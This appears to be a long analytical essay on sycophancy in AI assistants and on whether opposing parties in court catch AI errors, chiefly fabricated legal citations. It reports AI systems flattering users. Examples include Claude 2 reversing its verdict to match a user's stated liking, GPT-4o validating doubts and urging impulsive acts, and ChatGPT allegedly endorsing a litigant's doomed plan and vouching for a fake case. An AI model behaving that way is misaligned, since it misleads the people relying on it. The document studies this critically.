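# Adversarial institutions as a check on agreeable AI in high-stakes decisions

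## Why assistants agree with users, and what an opponent adds

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, draft documents and give advice. Each runs on a large language model, which developers train first to predict text and then to give replies that people find useful. These assistants have a persistent fault, which researchers call *sycophancy*, of shifting their answers toward what the user believes or wants when neither should affect the answer. For example, someone who asks whether a contract is binding should get the same answer whether she hopes to enforce it or escape it.

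People favour their own side too, and some institutions deal with this by giving somebody else a reason to look for mistakes. In a lawsuit, the opposing party loses if the claim succeeds, so it looks for flaws in the claim, and a judge decides between the two sides. Peer reviewers and auditors also check for mistakes, but with less at stake. Most conversations with an assistant include no opponent or reviewer to check the answer before the user acts on it.

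### What counts as sycophancy

Agreement alone doesn't show that an assistant is deferring to the user, because the user may be right. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree* proposes giving the assistant the same facts and task twice, varying only what the user seems to want. If the conclusion, the confidence or the choice of legal authorities changes, the user's wish has influenced the answer. The test then changes a fact that ought to matter, to check that the answer changes as it should. An assistant that disagrees by reflex fails this test just as badly.

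*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) includes two exchanges with Claude 2, an assistant from Anthropic, in which the user's prompts differ by one word. In both, the user asks for a brief comment on a sound argument that the sun looks yellow from the ground and white from space because sunlight mixes all the visible colours and the atmosphere scatters some of them more than others. When the user added "I really like the argument", Claude 2 called it "a strong scientific argument" with an accurate premise. When the user wrote "dislike" instead, Claude 2 said the argument "rests on a flawed premise" and gave the user a technical-sounding reason to dislike it, based on incorrect physics about the sun's emission spectrum.

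A reply can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives some cue about a belief or preference, the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift makes the reply a worse guide to the truth. Leaving out a correction or building on a doubtful premise without examining it meets the last condition, but warmth and sympathy alone do not.

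### How training produces it

The usual explanation for why assistants agree with users starts with their training on human preferences. After training a model on a large body of text and on sample answers, developers show people pairs of replies to the same message and record which reply each person prefers. They use those choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to score replies. They then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the people choosing even slightly prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model scores those replies higher, and the adjustment makes the assistant produce them more often.

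Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's own data. They labelled each pair of replies on 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected which reply was chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistaken user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still won 45% of the time.

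*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for the adjustment step. In its model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average value of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing replies than for correcting ones. In a hypothetical case where every agreeing reply scores one point above every correcting reply and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7. This raises agreement with a false claim from 20% to about 40% in a model that was already unreliable on that claim, but only from 1% to 2.7% in a model that rarely agreed with it.

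Two studies from late 2026 suggest that human approval is a smaller cause of sycophancy than it had seemed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured three small open models at every stage of training on three tests of sycophancy. Before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined human choices between replies. In three datasets, people chose the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between replies, the margin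 reached 23.4 points on mistaken claims about morals and personal disputes.

These findings are consistent with the result from Shapira and colleagues, which describes what happens if the scores favor agreement. They suggest that this bias is often modest, and that models are already agreeable when they reach this stage, as Sharma and colleagues noticed in 2023. Better human ratings alone would probably not fix the problem.

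Ratings can still make a system sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update that reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025 added a reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

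Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the approval of users who were pleased by the sycophancy, and released the update.

### How current models measure

Anthropic reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies that discourage or moralize too much. In outside tests, sycophancy rates remain high when the user keeps pushing. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, ran eight recent models through 390 conversations in which a simulated user sends five messages and presses for a favoured answer. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6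 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would miss nearly all of them.

An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate to 3.1%, but it also made the replies colder. The share of conversations in which the model ignored or mishandled what the user had confided rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. When Pulipaka and colleagues asked four models for both accuracy and warmth, the prompt avoided most of this problem, though they had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

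These figures do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because the designers wrote the conversations to provoke it and kept the harder versions. Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, counted five ways of measuring sycophancy, and none of the studies they reviewed asked people whether the replies seemed sycophantic to them. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that one popular benchmark changes the timing and strength of the user's pushback together, so it is hard to know which one changed the model's answer. On their own test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found rates of inappropriate agreement between 0.18% and 47.88% across 14 models, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

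High stakes do not seem to make the models more careful. Pulipaka and colleagues found that the seriousness of a scenario barely changed the failure rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, and the increase was almost identical at high and medium stakes.

### Three kinds of error

A hypothetical case shows three kinds of error that matter for the rest of the argument. A landlord wants to keep a tenant's deposit and asks an assistant for help. The assistant drafts a letter that cites a nonexistent court decision. The letter also relies on real statutes, but the assistant accepts the landlord's account of the damage without asking about the photographs from the day the tenant moved in. The landlord then mentions that he might change the locks while the tenant is away for the weekend,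 and the assistant calls this a reasonable way to protect his property.

The nonexistent decision is a fabricated citation. An assistant may invent a case because the user wants support, but it can also do so without any sycophancy, since a language model generates plausible text and a plausible case name need not belong to a real case. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists in minutes. This makes fabricated citations easy to count, which is a large part of why they dominate the public record. Because they are so easy to check, a high catch rate for them is weak evidence that the other errors in the landlord's conversation would be caught.

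The rest of the letter is a one-sided argument. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, found a pattern in which the model takes the client's story and interests as its starting point and then uses real legal knowledge to support them. The result is "professionally packaged error". Every statute cited in such a letter may be real and accurately described. The weakness is in the facts that the landlord left out and the assistant never asked for, and a reader needs either those facts or some expertise to see it.

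An assistant that approves the lockout endorses a bad plan. Its approval may make the landlord surer of the plan without leaving any document. In such cases, the assistant may be capable of a better answer than the one it gives. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of personal disputes with their replies to the person involved. Models that had judged the person to be in the wrong often left that judgment out of the reply.

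The landlord could have caught the fabricated citation by looking it up, but he is the person least able to spot the problems with the one-sided letter and the lockout. Both errors support what he already believed, so nothing in the reply seems wrong to him. He supplied the facts, and the ones he left out are those he overlooks or would rather forget. He also sees only one answer. In the sun example, a reader comparing the two replies can easily see the assistant change its position, but each user would have seen only one confident paragraph. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) makes the general point that a model that adopts the user's position amplifies it without testing it, and the user leaves more confident without having encountered anything new. Experiments have since measured how this affects people's choices.

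A wary user can counter an assistant's tendency to agree, for instance by presenting the plan as somebody else's. But the users who most need to do this may be the least likely to suspect a problem. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, users who showed little openness to disagreement got inappropriate agreement 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% for those who showed a lot.

### What an opponent needs

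The tenant has what the landlord lacks, a reason to want the letter to be wrong. That motive does nothing by itself. For an adversarial check to work, five things have to hold:

- **Motive.** Someone loses if the claim stands, and so goes looking for the flaw.
- **Access.** That person sees the output. The tenant gets the letter but not the conversation behind it.
- **Competence.** The tenant can produce the photographs. Spotting a misread statute may take a lawyer.
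- **Time.** The objection arrives before the decision takes effect. A dispute over a deposit can wait for a hearing. A lockout happens over a weekend.
- **A decider who listens.** A judge has to hear the tenant and be free to rule against the landlord.

A cooperative check may supply all of these except the motive. Suppose the landlord shows the letter to his business partner. The partner may know more law than the tenant, and can read the whole conversation days before the letter goes out. But the partner also wants to keep the deposit, so a letter that pleases one will tend to please both. OpenAI's testers had a different problem. They had competence, access and time, and they noticed something, but OpenAI gave more weight to good numbers than to their objection.

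Opponents are an imperfect check because they attack true claims as readily as false ones, leaving the decider to sort them out. Economists who model advocacy have studied this problem. Opponents also have reason to point out only the errors that hurt them. If an assistant talks the landlord into a hopeless legal strategy, the tenant gains by keeping quiet.

### The arithmetic of survival

As a hypothetical example of how much an opponent could add, suppose a user catches 10% of an assistant's errors and an opponent independently catches 60%. The user alone would miss 90% of the errors. With an opponent, an error survives only if both miss it, which happens 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

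That result depends heavily on the two sides catching errors independently. Suppose instead that 30% of errors are blind spots both sides share, perhaps because the tenant's adviser ran the letter through a similar assistant, and that the two catch rates apply only to the remaining 70%. The share of errors that survive rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 55%. The user alone would have let 93% through, so the opponent now removes 38 percentage points of error, down from 54. Even a more skilled opponent cannot reduce the share below 30%. Errors that hurt only the user also belong in that 30%, since nobody on the other side will mention them.

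The opponent's 60% catch rate also depends on the five conditions. If each holds independently nine times out of ten, all five hold in 0.9⁵ = 59% of cases, so even an opponent who never missed a flaw under those conditions would catch only about 60% of flaws. If any condition fails outright, the opponent catches nothing. The tenant who comes home to a changed lock, for example, had no chance to object beforehand, so that error's chance of surviving returns to 90%.

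## Fabricated citations in court: who finds them and who misses them

Courts offer the fullest record of opponents checking work that an AI helped write. Opponents have caught many invented cases in briefs, but they have also missed many, and sometimes the judge missed them too. An adversarial check should work well in court, because the other side receives a copy of the brief, has a reason to attack it and can look up the cases it cites, and a judge decides between the two sides.

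Fabricated citations are weak evidence about sycophantic errors, but they show that when checking is simple, it helps a lot to have an opponent who is motivated to do it.

### What the counts can show

The largest count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material made up by an AI (a "hallucination"), usually fake citations. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

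The quarterly totals fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, but some of the fall may be due to decisions that have not been added yet. Subtracting the year's 1,390 decisions from the database's total leaves 944 from before 2026. The database held only about 712 when that year began, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then. The totals for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

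Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions for language suggesting that a judge could not find a cited case. He counted 111 such decisions between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, involving at least 211 nonexistent cases. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 87 of them (78%), self-represented litigants had cited the fake cases.

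Self-represented litigants are also the largest group elsewhere. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database as of October 2026, according to a count by Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data. They also account for 64% of the 100 entries in the British collection that Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, though some of those entries are only suspected cases. Lee warns that such shares do not show which group makes more errors. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI, or how closely courts and opponents read them.

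All of these counts include only detected errors, because a fake case that got past the opponent and the judge leaves no decision to list. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides some 40 million American cases filed since 2023 by the 955 or so documented hallucination cases and gets one for every 41,000 cases filed. That is a rate of published detection. Measuring how well courts catch fakes would require the total number of filings that contain them, which nobody has.

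Because of this gap, people can read the same kind of data in opposite ways. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered", while Macintosh Zheng calls the problem systemic. Both have built tools for checking citations, so neither has an obvious commercial reason to play the problem down, but the counts don't show who is right.

No published breakdown shows how many fabricated citations opponents found and how many judges found. Charlotin's database has columns for the court, the type of party, the AI tool and the penalty, but none for who noticed the error. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn read the court orders behind 114 American cases involving lawyers and recorded who had filed the errors. She found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. But her sample combines cases that opposing counsel exposed with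 cases that the court uncovered itself.

A breakdown of who found each fake could help estimate how many both opponents and judges miss, but only if the two groups search independently. Suppose opponents flag 60 fakes in a set of briefs. Judges check the same briefs without seeing those objections and find 50, including 30 of the 60. The judges found half of the fakes the opponents flagged, so they probably found about half of all fakes, which puts the total near 100. Together the two groups found 80, so about 20 escaped. In practice, a judge usually has the opponent's brief before checking anything, so even a complete breakdown would not be enough to make this estimate.

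The database probably undercounts the fake citations that opposing lawyers catch. If one lawyer calls another about a fake case and the second lawyer withdraws the brief, the judge may never write about it. When a judge finds the fake, a written decision is much more likely.

### When the opponent finds the error

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Opposing counsel and the court challenged the citations, and the judge fined the lawyers $5,000.

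*Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how a persistent party exposed false citations in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal case in New York. Affable, one of the defendants, filed a brief with numerous false citations. The lawyers who noticed represented another defendant, Top Experience Company, rather than the plaintiff. They sent Affable's lawyer a list of the errors and asked for a correction. When nothing happened, they wrote to the judge. Affable's lawyer then filed more AI-generated material and, at a hearing, "chose to give many answers, only a few of which were true". In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments, and allowed Top's lawyers to seek their fees.

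Large firms make these errors too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, wrote to a New York bankruptcy court to admit citation errors in an emergency motion. The firm had policies and training on the use of AI, but its lawyers had not followed them. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, had found and reported the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its work and found errors in earlier filings as well. Its internal procedures were a cooperative check with plenty of expertise and full access to the draft, while the opposing firm had less access but more reason to look for errors.

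People who file fabricated citations do not always stop when an opponent finds them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the lender's counsel found six nonexistent cases in the borrower's opening brief. The borrower's lawyer called them citation or formatting errors and cited more fake cases in his defence. His reply brief acknowledged "a serious error" but contained still more. He cited 23 fake cases in all.

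In these cases the opponent had a lot to gain, because exposing a fake citation discredits the lawyer who filed it and can win the opponent money or even a judgment. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeals court ordered a party's lawyers to pay just over $8,000 after the other side identified AI errors in their brief. In another case that Barago describes, a California federal judge let a party refile its motion without the fake cases but barred it from replacing them with real ones.

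### When the opponent misses it

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, the plaintiff's lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fake, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel's AI Hallucinations?* (2025). The defendants' lawyers had answered the brief on its merits and apparently learned of the fakes only when the court ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain them.

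Eugene Volokh, a law professor, offers an explanation for such failures in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*. Lawyers will read a case that is critical to the opponent's argument, but they have little reason to track down the many citations that support side points or undisputed rules. Software that checks citations in bulk helps, but the client still has to pay for the time the lawyer spends examining each warning, confirming that it isn't just a typing error and writing up the result.

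A lawyer who cares only about the client's costs will check a citation if *pG* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that it is fake, *G* is what the client gains from exposing it and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose each check costs $100 and one citation in a hundred is fake. If exposing a fake on the central question is worth $50,000, the check is worth $500 on average, so the lawyer makes it. If exposing a fake on a side point is worth $2,000, the check is worth only $20, so the lawyer skips it. A fake on a side point can therefore survive even against a competent, highly motivated opponent.

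*Landberg v. City of New York*, a 2026 appeal, partly fits this account. The appellant faced a property owner and the city, each with its own lawyer, and neither reported the fabricated citations. The owner's lawyer promised to check every case in future, even those cited for "general principles of law". The city's lawyer had read the briefs but concentrated on whether the city had received written notice of the problem, and said the faulty material "was not our issue". The presiding judge, Hector LaSalle, was not persuaded that the fakes were peripheral, because the appellant's lawyer had cited several and used one as part of his argument. The second opponent added little protection because each lawyer read mainly for the points that affected their own client.

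*Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case, fits the account less well. Judge Laurie Miller discovered the fake citations by looking up the key cases, the ones a rational opponent should read. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed any of the cited cases. The judge found the problem only after the hearing, where the two sides had argued over the brief that relied on the fake citations.

The missed fake citations also made the judges' work harder. LaSalle said that after seeing the appellant's brief, he turned to the other side's papers, expecting to find the problem mentioned there. "We rely on the bar so much in what we do", he told the lawyers. A busy judge may take an opponent's silence as a sign that the citations are sound.

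### A duty to check the other side

Judges have responded by telling lawyers that checking an opponent's citations is part of their job. Miller wrote in *Nuvola* that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases, and that lawyers on both sides must do a basic check. Federal judges in Texas and Mississippi have said much the same. In *Dec v. Mullin* (2026), a federal appeals court in Chicago said the opposing lawyers' failure to catch the errors "gives us pause", though less than the errors themselves.

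Some courts have denied legal fees to parties who failed to point out their opponents' fabricated citations. In *Noland*, the court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 and found the appeal frivolous, which could have justified making him pay the defendants' legal fees. It refused to award them because the defendants had not alerted the court to the fakes. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York federal case, two defendants pointed out nonexistent cases in the plaintiff's papers. The judge denied fees to a third defendant, who had filed a reply that did not mention the fake cases and asked for fees only after the judge had taken up the issue.

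Volokh at first thought that lawyers had no general duty to check the other side's citations. He now advises those who have the software to run it on opponents' filings, mainly because judges get annoyed when they don't. He doubts that courts will punish a lawyer merely for missing a fake. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. But April Dawson, a law school dean who tracks these decisions, argues that representing a client properly already includes reading the cases the opponent relies on, and that a lawyer who does so will notice if a case doesn't exist.

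Both have a point. Dawson's argument is strong for the central citations, which the *Nuvola* lawyer had no good excuse for ignoring. It is weaker for the rest, because the duty makes one client pay to correct the other side's carelessness. Courts can shift that cost back by awarding fees to lawyers who find fakes, but those awards don't cover the hours lawyers spend checking briefs that turn out to have none.

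Refusing fees is also a weak deterrent. In the hypothetical above, checking 25 side citations costs $2,500. If missing a fake could cost the client a $40,000 fee award, the full check is worth the money only when the chance of losing that award exceeds 6.25%. But the client loses the award only if the brief contains a fake, the lawyer misses it and somebody else finds it. If software reduces the cost of the whole check to $200, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Making checks cheaper may therefore encourage more checking than harsher penalties would. Judges also cannot penalize an opponent for missing a fake that nobody finds, and those are the cases where the failure does the most harm.

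Regulators have focused on the people who file court documents. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch for its citations, quotations and holdings. Ontario already requires parties to certify that the cases they cite are authentic. Macintosh Zheng points out that a litigant who doesn't know that AI invents cases will sign such a certificate in good faith.

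The ability to check also depends on money. Many American decisions are hard to find without a subscription to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. A bank can easily check the citations of a self-represented borrower, but the borrower may have no practical way to confirm that a case cited by the bank's lawyer is fake. Checking is easier in Canada, which has a free national database, CanLII. A tribunal there has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

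### When the court adopts the error

In some cases every check failed, at least for a time. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over unpaid legal fees in Mississippi, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that Judge Sharion Aycock could not find some of the authorities cited in the briefs. One out-of-state lawyer on each side admitted to using AI without verifying the results. Each worked with a local lawyer who had signed the briefs without reviewing them and didn't know AI had been used.

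Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers in June 2026, fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her court's district for two years. She also cancelled the trial, as 404 Media reports in *Judge Learns Lawyers on Both Sides of Case Used AI*. The local lawyers, whom she compared to a rubber stamp, were supposed to check their own side's work but did not.

The two sides in *Withers* had opposite interests, but neither verified its own citations. A lawyer who doesn't verify her own citations is unlikely to verify her opponent's, so the judge was the only independent check.

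In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a California dispute over visits to a pet dog, neither the opposing lawyer nor the trial judge caught two fake citations. Munoz's lawyer cited the fake cases in a letter refusing the visits. Torres's lawyer answered the letter without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited the same cases as real, and the judge adopted it.

When Torres appealed, the appeals court agreed that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on the fake cases. But in March 2026 it held that Torres had given up the right to complain, because his own lawyer had failed to object and had put the fake cases in the proposed order. This penalty is much heavier than a refused fee, and it falls on the client. The ruling also stands, even though the court knows that the cases behind it do not exist.

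In busy courts, a judge who has decided how to rule often asks a lawyer to draft a proposed order, then edits and signs it. This saves time but weakens the last check, because the judge starts from a text that one side wrote. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* describes an earlier Georgia divorce case in which the husband's lawyer drafted the order, the trial judge signed it, and an appeals court vacated it because it seemed to rest on fake cases. In May 2026 a California appeals court reversed a judgment in *H.C. v. Contreras*, a case in which Charlotin lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI.

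The most serious example is the murder case of Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence in Georgia for chasing and shooting a driver who had been involved in a hit-and-run. According to Justice Land's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), when Payne asked for a new trial, the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request with a brief that cited nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support her argument. Leslie then drafted most of the trial judge's order denying the request. The judge revised her draft but left the fake cases in. Law & Crime reports that the draft ran to 37 pages and the final order to 33.

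Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, and Leslie filed another brief with faulty citations. At the hearing in March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson let both sides finish their arguments before he raised the problem, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). "Before you sit down, there's one more thing I need to ask you about," he told Leslie. She said she was not aware of any fake cases.

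The justices had identified nine bad citations. Leslie then reviewed her work and found 12 more, which she blamed on her use of AI, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court*. The state's highest court had therefore initially found fewer than half of the errors that eventually came to light. In May the court threw out the order refusing a new trial and sent the case back to the trial court. It also suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026).

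Payne's case had the conditions an adversarial check is supposed to need. The defendant had an enormous stake in the outcome, the citations could be checked, and a judge had to rule on them. The fabricated citations still passed from a brief into a court order and remained there until the appeal. If Payne had not appealed, the order would probably still stand, and her case would not appear in any count of such cases.

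### Invented cases and misstated ones

A search can settle whether a case exists, but deciding whether it supports an argument requires reading it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) of Princeton University tested how well AI systems handle both tasks and measured how often assistants invent citations.

Researchers measured how often ChatGPT invents citations by asking eight versions of it to write legal documents from the same 92 prompts, which they had modelled on real filings that contained fakes. Each version had been the default for free users at some point. The researchers then checked more than 8,000 citations, counting one as fake if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case. The share of fake citations fell from about 25% in the early GPT-3.5 versions to 1.23% in the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57%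 in GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that better models explain the fall in cases during 2026. However, the newest model in the experiment was GPT-5.1, so the results cannot show what happened afterwards. The study also found that newer versions cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Even at the same error rate, an opponent would have more citations to check and would recognize fewer of them.

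For the checking test, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. They changed some citations to point to cases that did not exist and paired some real case names with other cases' reference numbers. They also changed page numbers, replaced a word or two in quotations and rewrote descriptions of a court's holding, meaning what it had decided. The test also included 300 statements of holdings that language models had written for an earlier study. The AI systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and take up to 30 steps on each excerpt.

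The table gives each system's recall, meaning the share of the errors that it found.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |

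All three systems found every nonexistent case. Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. These errors waste a reader's time but rarely change who should win. Misstated holdings can change that, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 40% of them, while Qwen3.6-27B missed about half.

The scores for both invented cases and misstated holdings are probably too high. The researchers created nonexistent cases using names of law reports that do not exist, whereas a chatbot usually invents a case in a real series. The systems did almost as well on the mismatched names, which are closer to what chatbots produce. Of the 300 statements of holdings from the earlier study, 258 were wrong. Recall does not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every statement as wrong would score well.

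False alarms were common. Only 41% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained an error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, did better at 76%, but it found only 63% of all the errors, compared with GPT-5's 84%. Many false alarms involved real cases that were missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of those cases as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Each false alarm gives a lawyer another citation to look up by hand, which is the burden Volokh described. Newer models may need less of this help, but they will still have difficulty confirming a decision they cannot open.

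The systems found more than ten mistakes by the original human authors, mostly misspelled names and wrong numbers, that had been in federal appeal briefs for years. Researchers could also use a tool like this to estimate what share of all errors opponents and judges report. They could run it on a random sample of recent briefs, confirm the warnings by hand and compare the confirmed errors with the reported ones.

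Court decisions suggest that human readers also find invented cases more easily than misstated ones. Of the 50 newest entries in Charlotin's database at the end of May 2026, 28 involved a misrepresented case or rule, and in 26 of those the filing also contained something invented. One explanation is that chatbots tend to make both errors in the same document. Another is that an invented case alerts the reader, who then checks everything else. If the second is right, a brief that misstates real cases but invents none is more likely to go unnoticed. It may also be missing from the database even when the opponent objects, because a judge may treat the misstatement as ordinary bad lawyering.

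Misstatements of real cases matter more as invented cases become rarer. In February 2026, a federal appeals court in New Orleans observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Barago gives the example of a lawyer who cites a real decision to show that an appeals court should defer to the trial judge, but the court in that decision reviewed the issue afresh. Searching for the case's name would not reveal the error, because the case exists.

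Opposing lawyers are most likely to read the cases that could decide the dispute, and showing that such a case doesn't support the other side has long been part of their job. They may therefore be more likely to catch a misstated holding from a central case than an invented case cited on a side point, even though the misstatement takes more work to expose.

The Princeton test does not cover one-sided arguments like the landlord's letter, where a good opponent can supply the missing facts. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists "arguments that quietly hurt the client" among AI's legal mistakes. The test does not cover these either, and an opponent has no reason to point them out.

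## Chatbot advice that ended in court: Dela Torre and Krafton

In two lawsuits from 2025 and 2026, a chatbot had helped someone carry out a bad plan. In one, a woman tried to undo a settlement with her insurer. In the other, the head of a games company tried to avoid a payment he had agreed to in a contract. Someone on their own side warned each of them that the plan would not work, but both went ahead with ChatGPT's help. Invented citations played almost no part in either case. Judges ruled against both of them, but by then other people had already lost a great deal.

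### Dela Torre and the settled claim

The public account of what ChatGPT told Graciela Dela Torre comes from her opponent, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, which sued OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on March 4, 2026. The filings and rulings Nippon lists are court records, but its description of the conversation is an allegation it has not yet had to prove.

According to Nippon Life (2026), Dela Torre received disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow until the company stopped them in November 2021. She sued. In January 2024 she accepted a payment, gave up all claims connected with the policy and agreed to end the case permanently. On January 3, 2025, she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied on January 7 that there had been no such errors, that she had signed a release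 and that she could not reopen the case.

Dela Torre then allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, because the reply invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility for her dissatisfaction. She fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to get out of the settlement.

ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal court reopen a finished case on a few limited grounds. One of its arguments was that Dela Torre's own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, but the part of the rule it relied on covers misconduct by an opposing party, not by a party's own lawyers. The rule is real, so looking it up would have exposed the error only if the reader noticed whose misconduct it covers.

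On February 13, 2025, the court refused to reopen the case, holding that Dela Torre's "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had sued two other companies, and on March 10 she added Nippon to that lawsuit. Nippon lists nearly 90 papers that she filed in the two cases, and alleges that ChatGPT wrote or helped write all of them.

One of those papers did contain a fabricated citation. Nippon's lawyers looked it up and found only unrelated employment cases. When they asked ChatGPT whether it knew the case, it answered yes and supplied a summary. That answer would have reassured a self-represented litigant who used ChatGPT to check the citation. As in the cases described earlier, the opponent caught the error by looking up the citation, but removing it would not have improved the lawsuit.

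### Was the answer sycophantic?

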